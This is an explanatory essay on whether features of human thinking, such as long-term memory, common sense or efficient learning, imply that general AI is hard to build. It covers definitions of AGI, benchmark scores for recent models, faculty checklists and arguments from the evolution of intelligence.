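# Features of human thinking and the difficulty of building general AI

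## The question and the terms it uses

People have long argued that because human thinking has some unusual feature, such as common sense or the ability to learn from a few examples, a machine with a person's range of abilities must be hard to build. Chess was an early test of this reasoning. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, noted that people generally believed skilful play required thinking. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further and guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat every human player. He thought programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry.

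IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. After an earlier match, which Kasparov won, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the machine could not answer even basic questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

Hofstadter inferred that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well because people use theirs to do so. The inference failed for chess, but it might still hold for common sense or for the ability to combine familiar ideas into new ones. The question is what we can infer from a feature of human thinking about the difficulty of building general AI. Much of the disagreement over this question arises because the words "general", "hard" and "unusual" each have several meanings.

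### General AI, narrow AI and language models

General AI is a system that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including tasks that nobody built it for. Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue was narrow AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the ways researchers classify AI systems, gives the example of programs that predict the shapes of proteins. It also reports the criticism that two categories are too few, because generality comes in degrees and a system can master many kinds of task without mastering nearly all of them.

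Most of the literature calls general AI "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the physicist Mark Gubrud in 1997, and definitions have multiplied since. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In a 2016 study of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser proposed a test based on whether a machine could do 95% of listed American occupations at least as well as the median paid worker. It would be allowed at most six months of training and could cost no more than 10,000 times as much as the worker. The AI researcher François Chollet focuses instead on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

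The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks this claim against five families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic family could not settle it without evidence about machines replacing workers.

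A more radical complaint is that people are not general either. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, observe that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is weak compared with ordinary chess software. They argue that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see what they are unable to do. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but a weaker one to the idea of general AI. The definition above requires general AI to match people, and it does not assume that people can solve every possible problem.

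Language models are hard to classify as narrow or general. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the settings to make the one that did come next more probable. To write, the trained model picks a likely word or fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers then usually train the model further on tasks, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Predicting the next fragment is a very narrow task, yet the resulting model can translate, write programs and answer questions about law.

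Developers usually surround a model with a harness, software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the model and its harness together. They concede that the same model will then look more intelligent in a better harness, much as a person might with a calculator.

### Four senses of "hard"

Someone who calls general AI hard to build may mean that it is impossible in principle, that the design is hard to discover, that the machine would need too much computing power or data, or that current methods cannot produce it.

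The claim that general AI is impossible in principle is the boldest of these, since it rules out success however much time and money engineers have. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) lists its best-known defenders. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people surpass any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought, which is a weaker claim than denying that any machine at all could. As Chalmers points out, Penrose allows that the brain is a physical mechanism that exploits certain quantum processes, and if so, engineers might build a device that exploits them too.

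A design can be hard to discover even when it is possible and its parts are cheap. Muehlhauser gives the example of the honeybee. Computers had probably matched a bee brain's processing power well before 2016, but nobody yet knew how to build tiny robots that could find their own energy and build a home in the wild. The roboticist Rodney Brooks compared the wait for human-level AI to the wait for gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists first observed in 2015. Brooks expected human-level AI to take even longer, perhaps hundreds of years.

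A task can also be difficult when the method is known, because the method may need too much computation or data. Shannon described a procedure for flawless chess in a few sentences: list every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards to find the best first move. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10<sup>120</sup>. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one line of play per microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. (The correct result from these figures is about 10<sup>106</sup> years.) On data, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that the methods of the time needed far more examples than people do.

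Claims about current methods are the most common kind, and what they cover depends on when they were made. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, collects such claims in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*. It counts a technique as current if engineers already know it and it involves no "qualitatively new ideas". The list includes arguments that such techniques cannot produce common sense or an understanding of cause and effect.

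An argument for one of these claims does not establish another. Hofstadter, for example, accepted that general AI was possible but thought it would be very hard to discover. In remarks that appear in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he explains that he saw no reason in principle why computers could not rival human intelligence, but expected them to need hundreds of years. Similarly, Shannon's calculation shows that one method of playing perfect chess requires far too much computation to be practical, but not that strong chess does. Shannon went straight on to describe a method that requires less computation, which looks a few moves ahead and then estimates how good each position is.

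The claim that current methods cannot produce general AI is especially easy to confuse with the claim that general AI is a long way off. Muehlhauser describes forecasters who list abilities that machines lack, such as long-term memory and hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), and conclude that general AI must be at least 20 years away. He had seen nobody support that number with much more than intuition. Even a complete and accurate list would not show how long general AI will take, since researchers might find the missing idea next year or not for a century.

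### Three senses of "unusual"

Whether a feature of human thinking is unique among animals is a poor guide to how difficult engineers will find it to reproduce. Language with a full grammar is the standard candidate for a uniquely human feature, and written arithmetic is a less disputable one. Yet pocket calculators do arithmetic better than any person. Roboticists have spent decades trying to reproduce seeing and walking, which many animals can do.

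A feature might instead be unusual because no machine has had it so far. The evidence for this bears directly on machines, but it goes out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the tests that psychologists use on people and scored AI models in ten areas, each worth a tenth of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience and retain what is learned. That gap remained in 2025, but others had narrowed quickly. The score for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, rose from zero to seven points out of ten.

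Machines may instead have the ability but acquire it far less efficiently than people do. A child learns to speak from much less language than developers use to train a language model. How much this matters depends on the definition of intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence by the efficiency of learning, so by his definition an inefficient learner is less intelligent, however well it ends up performing. If intelligence is measured by performance, inefficiency means that developers need more data and money, and it prevents general AI only if either runs out.

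People can easily switch between these meanings without noticing. For example, the fact that no other animal has grammar does not show that machines would take long to master it. Language models now write grammatical prose in dozens of languages.

### Performance and inner nature

Some of the most famous objections to AI concern a different question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Artificial Intelligence* separates whether machines can think at all from whether their intelligence can approach or surpass the human level. Two thought experiments show why this distinction is useful.

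In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he could not read, and a set of rules in English for matching one string of symbols to another by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

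A year later the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that works by looking up its replies. Its programmers first list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is extremely long but finite. Whenever the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. Block judged that the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would converse sensibly about anything.

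Both philosophers assume from the start that the machine performs as a person would. If they are right, a machine could do everything a person does and still lack a mind, but neither argument gives any reason to expect a machine to fail at a task. Chalmers therefore proposed measuring intelligence entirely by what a system does and would do, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. AI Impacts leaves out arguments about inner features for the same reason. The question of how hard it is to build general AI is about performance in this sense.

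How a system works still matters as evidence of what it will do next. Block describes another character, Jones, who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Against only one opponent, he would no longer play brilliantly. Similarly, an AI model can score well on a test because the questions were in its training data, which is why Burnell and colleagues want tests that developers keep private. A good score is evidence of general ability only if the system would also do well on problems it has not seen.

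### AI systems in December 2026

Judged by performance, the best systems of December 2026 are plainly not narrow, but they still fall short of general AI. Their abilities are uneven, or "jagged", as Burnell and colleagues put it. A system can far surpass most people at one task and fail at another that people find easy. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten broad faculties, including learning, memory and social cognition, and expect that a serious weakness in even one would prevent a system from doing some real-world tasks that most people can do. The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 are more than a year old, too old to show which weaknesses remain.

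## How one argues from a human feature to the difficulty of general AI

GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage makes general AI look hard only if general AI needs that kind of memory and engineers will struggle to supply it. Critics of AI often argue for one of these claims and take the other for granted. Written out in full, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have some feature F.
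2. General ability requires F or something that does the same job (the necessity premise).
3. F is hard to build, and so is anything else that would do the same job (the engineering premise).
4. Therefore, general AI is hard to build.

A substitute for the human feature F is a different mechanism that gives a machine the performance that F gives people. Both premises have to cover substitutes, because a machine with a good substitute doesn't need F. The word "hard" also has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. If the engineering premise is true only of current methods, the conclusion is also true only of current methods.

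### Where each premise can fail

The first premise, that people have the feature, needs checking even when it seems obvious, because critics sometimes compare machines with an idealised person. For example, language models "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as confidently as facts, and one might argue that general ability requires never doing so. But people do it too. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in a test of very specific facts, while Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often and were approaching the human rate. A machine needs only to match the low human rate of hallucination, not to eliminate it.

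The history of flight shows how the necessity premise can fail. Birds fly by flapping their wings, and many early inventors built machines that flapped. A flapping wing both drives the bird forward and holds it up. An aeroplane uses an engine for the forward push and a fixed wing for lift. Powered flight needs lift and forward motion, but the inventors were wrong to think it also needs flapping. A necessity premise is therefore more likely to be true when it describes a feature by what it does than by how it works.

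Strong chess players consider only a few moves in each position, because they have learned from experience which ones deserve attention. Deep Blue had little of this intuition and made up for it by examining about 200 million positions per second. This worked because a program can list every legal move in chess and the rules determine who has won. Nobody can list the legal moves in running a school, so a critic can accept that chess does not require intuition and still maintain that general ability does.

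The board game Go is a better counterexample to the engineering premise. A typical position offers about 250 moves, too many for Deep Blue's approach, and programmers never found a good formula for scoring positions. A strong program did seem to need something like a player's intuition about which moves are promising. Engineers at Google DeepMind built a counterpart to that intuition by training neural networks on human games and on games the program played against itself. Their program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

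Some human features may still be necessary for general intelligence. Human learning depends on curiosity, imitation and watching where other people look. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned against hastily dismissing these as quirks, since they might be "convergent design features" that any general intelligence needs to some degree. This is plausible for curiosity, because any learner that explores has to choose what to explore. It is less plausible for watching where people look, which helps only a learner that can see people. Anyone who argues that general AI needs such features therefore has to defend the claim separately for each one.

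### When a substitute is good enough

Hendrycks and colleagues distrust substitutes for missing abilities, which they call "capability contortions". The models they tested retained nothing new after training, so developers relied on a long context window, the text a model can consider at once. A model can work on a large program, for example, if the whole program fits in the window. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive and fails on tasks that accumulate days or weeks of material. They are equally wary of search tools, which hide a model's unreliable recall.

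Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether an aid extends an ability or only stands in for a missing one. One of his tests is to take the aid away. A model that knows a user's preferences only while they are in its context window has learned nothing durable. However, this test is too strict for judging what a machine can do. Most accountants would do worse without a spreadsheet, but that doesn't mean they can't do accounts.

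Leaving the aid in place and changing the task is more informative. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does badly when researchers do this. Centaur is a language model further trained on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's behaviour in new experiments better than models that psychologists designed for the purpose. Yet it often predicted the same choices after researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading, which suggests that it was not using what the instructions meant. Richardson and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that intelligence consists in a process of trying, failing and revising, so matching outputs could never be enough. This claim about inner nature bears on the difficulty of general AI only where a difference in process leads to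 a difference in performance, as it did with Centaur.

Some substitutes work very well. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% in a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, giving it a memory that the standard harness lacked. But these tasks are short, so the result doesn't show whether such a memory would be adequate for weeks of work.

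### What critics had claimed by 2019

AI Impacts' list of arguments against current methods is a useful summary of the debate just before large language models became prominent. It centers on six capacities that researchers had described as necessary for human-level intelligence and as difficult or impossible to engineer with the methods of the time. AI Impacts notes that one could dispute either the necessity or the difficulty. Most of the claims, as briefly stated in the list, defend at most one of the two.

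| Capacity | What critics thought current methods could not do | What the claim leaves undefended |
|---|---|---|
| Causal models | Build rich and flexible explanations of what causes what | Necessity: written descriptions of causes and effects might be enough for most tasks |
| Compositionality | Exploit systematic relations between the parts of a sentence or thought | Engineering: networks of a different design might succeed |
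| Symbolic rules | Learn abstract rules instead of statistical patterns | Necessity: good enough patterns might do the same job |
| Hierarchical structure | Handle structures within structures, such as clauses within a sentence | Engineering: a network with no built-in means of doing so might learn one |
| Transfer learning | Apply the lessons of one task to another | Engineering: training on many tasks might produce the ability |
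| Common sense | Use everyday knowledge to understand language and new situations | Engineering: machines might acquire the knowledge from text |

The necessity premise is easiest to defend for common sense and transfer learning, because general AI has to handle tasks that nobody built it for, which almost by definition requires both. The critics' case then depends on the engineering premise, for which the evidence was mostly a record of failures to date. AI Impacts cites four sections whose titles begin "Deep learning thus far" from Gary Marcus's 2018 appraisal of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Such failures support the engineering premise only if there is some reason to expect them to continue.

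The list also includes two arguments from Marcus about how machines learn. The first is that intelligence relies on prior knowledge that engineers cannot yet give a machine through training, through simulated evolution or by hand. This argument defends the engineering premise more fully than most because it rejects three ways of supplying that knowledge, but it does not specify how much prior knowledge general ability requires. The second is that training a machine to human level would take more data than anyone could obtain. Supporting this claim would require estimates of both the data needed and the data available.

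AI Impacts lists three further arguments that do not rely on any human feature. They are that researchers had failed for decades to solve some tasks, that earlier predictions had failed, and that some other sciences have taken centuries. These arguments do not need the necessity premise, but they can go out of date. For example, one of the unsolved tasks was answering open-ended questions, which language models now do routinely.

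### Putting numbers on the argument

Suppose someone is 90% sure that people have feature F. Given that, they think it 50% likely that general ability requires F or a substitute. Given both, they think it 40% likely that F and all its substitutes are hard to build. None of these premises looks absurd, but the probability that all three are true, and so that the argument is sound, is only 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18.

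General AI might be hard for some other reason even if the argument fails, so the chance that it is hard is higher than 18%. A critic who sees a 30% chance of difficulty if the argument fails should put the total at 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.30, or about 43%. A critic can also raise the 18% by limiting the engineering premise to current methods, since 80% confidence in that narrower premise may be reasonable. The product then doubles to 36%, but the conclusion is only that general AI will require new methods.

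Critics usually name several features at once. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. If each of these six features has an independent 18% chance of making general AI hard, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.82<sup>6</sup>, or about 70%. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) proposes 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawing on AI research, anthropology, law and economics. On the same assumptions, 23 constraints would make it about 99% likely that general AI is hard, even though each argument alone would probably fail.

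The assumption of independence is wrong, however, because many of these abilities overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that advanced mathematics requires on-the-spot reasoning as well as mathematical skill, and that following a film requires hearing, vision and working memory. A single improvement can also help with several abilities, as Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress in AI to do. GPT-5 outscored GPT-4 in seven of the ten areas that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, although developers had made several separate changes, such as adding support for images and sound. The necessity premises also share a weakness, because they all rest on the single example of human intelligence. If general ability can take a very different form, many of them will fail together.

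If each of the six features independently had an 18% chance of remaining an obstacle, the chance that at least one would remain is 70%. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that a single training method will supply most of the features. If it does, each feature has a 2% chance of remaining an obstacle, and if it does not, each has a 34% chance. The average for each feature is still 18%, but the chance that at least one remains an obstacle falls to 52%. If either all six remained obstacles or none did, that chance would be 18%.

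Bakshi tries to avoid double counting by keeping a constraint only if any general intelligence would need it and it does not follow from another constraint. This helped him cut 30 candidates to 23. But constraints that do not follow from one another can still be statistically dependent, just as height and weight are different properties but taller people tend to be heavier.

### Why critics name what machines lack

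Critics who argue that general AI will be hard to build choose human features by looking at what machines currently do badly. They don't cite addition, for example, because machines can already add. This creates a selection effect, a distortion caused by considering only some cases. Critics stop mentioning a feature once machines have it, so their list of missing features would look just as discouraging if machines were improving quickly and its items changed every year.

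*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses interviews with experts to produce a newer list. It includes tasks whose results are hard to check, tasks that take people a long time, messy environments, reliability, learning on the job and original insight. Learning on the job resembles the transfer learning on the 2019 list, but that list's symbolic rules and hierarchical structure do not appear. Some of the difference comes from the choice of experts, since AISI mostly interviewed people who expect larger language models to lead to general AI.

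Most of those experts agreed that a failure to produce original insights of scientific value was a major shortcoming. In September 2026, as AGI Society reports, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. A critic could fairly reply that a proof is unusually easy to check, and AISI finds that models lag where checking is difficult. But this reply narrows the claim from original insight in general to insight in fields without quick tests.

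These lists still contain some evidence. If a feature remains on them for decades while others come and go, many attempts to build it have probably failed, which is a reason to think it is hard to build. The fact that machines lack everything on the list is not by itself a reason to think so.

Another common mistake is to infer that something is hard to build because we do not know how it works. This inference was reasonable when programmers had to write every ability into a machine as explicit rules, since they could not write down rules they did not know. It is much weaker now that developers can train machines instead. Linguists have no complete account of English grammar, yet models trained on text write grammatical English. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone understood heredity. Understanding how something works does not reliably mean that it is easy to build,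 either. Physicists understand nuclear fusion well, yet Rodney Brooks, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, observed that controlled fusion had been forty years away for more than sixty years.

### Human faculties as a checklist

One can reduce the selection effect by settling the list before looking at what machines can do. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten areas from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. Aguilera Briones approves of this because nobody can quietly drop an area in which a favoured system does badly. But the theory has its own bias. Psychologists built it by studying which scores rise and fall together from person to person, so an ability that almost everyone has to the same degree would hardly show up.

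The scores in each area, out of ten, were as follows:

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
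| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system's total score can mislead. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and its amnesia would still severely limit what it could do. So GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that 43% of the work toward general AI remained.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how one averages the scores. Adding them up lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies stricter rules to the same data. GPT-5 gets 16% with a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, and zero with a harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's preferred measure averages over a range of such rules and gives 24%.

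Even the 16% is partly an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so he replaces zeros with a millionth. With a thousandth, GPT-5 would have scored about 32%. The two rules also measure progress differently. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from zero to three out of ten, the simple total would rise by three points, while the geometric mean would jump to about 55%.

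The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Reynolds objects that equal weights are not neutral, because a slow system can still learn and reason, whereas one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. He suggests basing the weights partly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people, and gives an example in which reasoning counts for 14%, speed for 6% and memory storage for 7%. These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 64%. Memory storage counts for less than it did under equal weights, even though its absence was his main complaint. Because all people have some memory, how closely an ability tracks intelligence among them is a poor guide to how lacking memory would affect a machine.

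Some of the missing points are also harder to gain than others. Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott sort the gaps by the kind of advance each requires. They expect routine research and engineering to close nearly all of them, and think only memory storage needs a breakthrough. On that view, about 33 of the 43 missing points are routine, and the other ten account for most of the difficulty.

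The evidence in Khoja and Hiscott's article is stronger for some gaps than for others. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models improved from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On a test of whether filmed events are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance, and Khoja and Hiscott simply expect general progress to help. Khoja put the chance of a model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

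Burnell and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind in 2026, avoid some of these problems by giving no total score. Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, they would compare a system with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education and report the share of people it outperforms. They illustrate the method with three imaginary systems but score no real ones, partly because good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition do not yet exist.

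The two frameworks also differ on whether a machine may make up for a missing human ability by other means. Hendrycks and colleagues designed theirs to detect the particular abilities that people have, so that a machine could not pass by compensating for one it lacks. Burnell and colleagues measure what a system accomplishes, whatever mechanism or tools it uses, and think some aspects of human cognition will likely prove irrelevant to machines. Speed is worth a tenth of the total score in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework but is not among the ten faculties in Burnell and colleagues'. If psychologists and engineers can reasonably disagree about which abilities to list, the share of listed abilities that a machine lacks cannot measure how much work remains.

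### The case for such lists, and the case against

A list of faculties can still help explain why a system fails. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that AI improves fastest where developers have plenty of training data and good tests, and stalls where they have neither. Metacognition, mental flexibility, lifelong learning and emotional intelligence leave few traces in text, because people mostly use them in private. Standard tests largely omit them too, so developers may not notice the gap. Training can produce an ability that nobody understands, but it has trouble producing one that hardly appears in the data, and this gives the engineering premise a mechanism that most items on the 2019 list lacked.

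Mineault and colleagues illustrate this with a small programming task. They asked leading models from late 2025 for a web application for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code for the board but most often filled it with impossible positions. One had loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions, but did not use it. A less skilled human programmer would probably have tried the application and noticed the errors.

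They find a similar pattern in longer tasks. If a worker is equally likely to fail in every hour, the length of task they complete 80% of the time is about 32% of the length they complete half the time. A lower ratio means the risk of failure falls as the work goes on, as it would for someone who notices mistakes and recovers. The ratio has stayed at about 20% for models since GPT-4 and is 4% for people, though the human ratio may partly reflect differences between individuals, since mixing skilled and unskilled workers also lowers it. Despite whatever the models lacked, the length of task they completed half the time grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. The missing faculty may be a real weakness, but these results count against the idea that long tasks are impossible without it.

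Goldfeder and colleagues reject the human standard because they think human intelligence is specialised. They would aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to surpass people at any important human task and can also perform useful tasks that people cannot. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that calling human intelligence specialised confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

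They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn. The problems that people care about share a great deal of structure, so a single method could do well on nearly all of them.

Their objection weakens lists of human faculties more than it weakens the idea of matching people at tasks. A machine might do the work of a doctor, a lawyer and an engineer while remembering, attending and planning in ways unfamiliar to psychologists. It would still be general AI, even though it would do poorly on a test for human mechanisms.

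## What the evolution of human intelligence suggests

Natural selection produced every human faculty on these lists without understanding any of them. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec took this as a reason for optimism about AI. He compared it to the early days of aviation, when birds, bats and insects had already shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible. Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, and if evolution can do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long.

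This argument is attractive because nobody has to know which features general ability requires, since evolution supplied them all. Its weak point is the inference from what evolution did to what engineers can do. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine two ways of making that inference.

### Two versions of the argument

The argument from problem difficulty holds that if blind trial and error found a design for intelligence, such designs cannot be too rare or too well hidden, and engineers should find one too. This assumes that engineers can match evolution at the task. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives some encouraging examples: people mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, none of which evolution produced. But Muehlhauser's honeybee is a counterexample, since engineers could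 not copy it even with ample computing power. Shulman and Bostrom add that anyone with enough faith in engineers does not need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution could not.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on computing power instead of ingenuity. A genetic algorithm creates many variants of a program, tests them, and alters and combines the best to make new variants. If computers could carry out as much selection as nature did, they should eventually produce something as intelligent as a person.

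Both versions assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom's main objection is that the fact that we evolved intelligence doesn't show this, because we would have observed that fact however hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom describe two hypotheses about how intelligence evolves. Under Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligent beings. Under Hard Intelligence, the path has enormous gaps, and only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life produces intelligent beings.

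Suppose someone thinks these hypotheses equally likely and then considers that intelligence evolved on Earth. If the first is true, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that intelligence evolved there. If the second is true, civilisations are extremely rare, but each will find the same thing. The observation is equally certain on both hypotheses, so the odds stay at fifty-fifty.

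Shulman contrasts the evolution of intelligence with that of sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. A civilisation can arise on a planet where no animal has sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on such a planet, so the existence of sonar on Earth is good evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve. The same reasoning applies to wings, which limits Moravec's comparison. The existence of birds suggests that flight evolves fairly readily, while the existence of humans shows only that intelligence is possible.

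Even if evolution produced general ability only once, by a fluke, that would still refute the claim that no physical mechanism can have it. The selection effect bears on the separate question of how hard the design is to find.

### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

One might reply that if intelligence were so hard to evolve, we would probably not exist. Whether this reply works depends on an unsettled question in probability theory, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

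Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You are certain to have a number from 1 to 10 if the coin landed heads, but have only a 1% chance of one if it landed tails. Once you see such a number, heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101.

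Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number you should think tails is 100 times as likely. The low room number then favours heads by the same factor, so heads and tails become equally likely again.

The two rules differ much more over evolution. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, the Self-Sampling Assumption implies that our existence is no evidence either way. The Self-Indication Assumption multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence by 10<sup>1000</sup>, because on that hypothesis 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many planets produce observers like us. Even if the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, it would hardly change the conclusion.

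Two observations qualify this result slightly. Intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and we see no sign of it elsewhere. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few civilisations would arise so late or see no sign of others. The Self-Indication Assumption therefore favours the hypothesis that intelligence takes billions of years to evolve but arises fairly often.

A serious problem with this rule is that anyone who accepts it and gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they live in one. The rule is also suspect because it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Those who reject it have to look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't undermine, and Shulman and Bostrom find some in other animals and in the timing of evolution.

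### What crows and octopuses add

Our existence guarantees that one line of ancestors led to human intelligence, but not that any other animals are clever. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, are at least as impressive. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

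Flexible learning and tool use thus evolved from simple nervous systems several times. This is strong evidence against the idea that those abilities are extremely hard to evolve once an animal has neurons. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) add that nearly every ability behind human technology, including communication and learning from one generation to the next, has a precursor in some other species.

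However, the brains of crows and octopuses may work in ways that do not scale up, just as Deep Blue's method did not extend beyond chess. These animals also inherited their neurons from an ancestor they share with us, and that ancestor might have been extraordinarily lucky to have them. Such luck could be easy to miss. For example, all eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had, even though eyes seem to have evolved independently many times.

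No other living species has evolved from the intelligence of a crow to that of an engineer. This last step may be hard, but humans may also have prevented other species from taking it. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among our relatives, and that our species could then have driven the others to extinction. Scientists still debate whether this happened to the Neanderthals.

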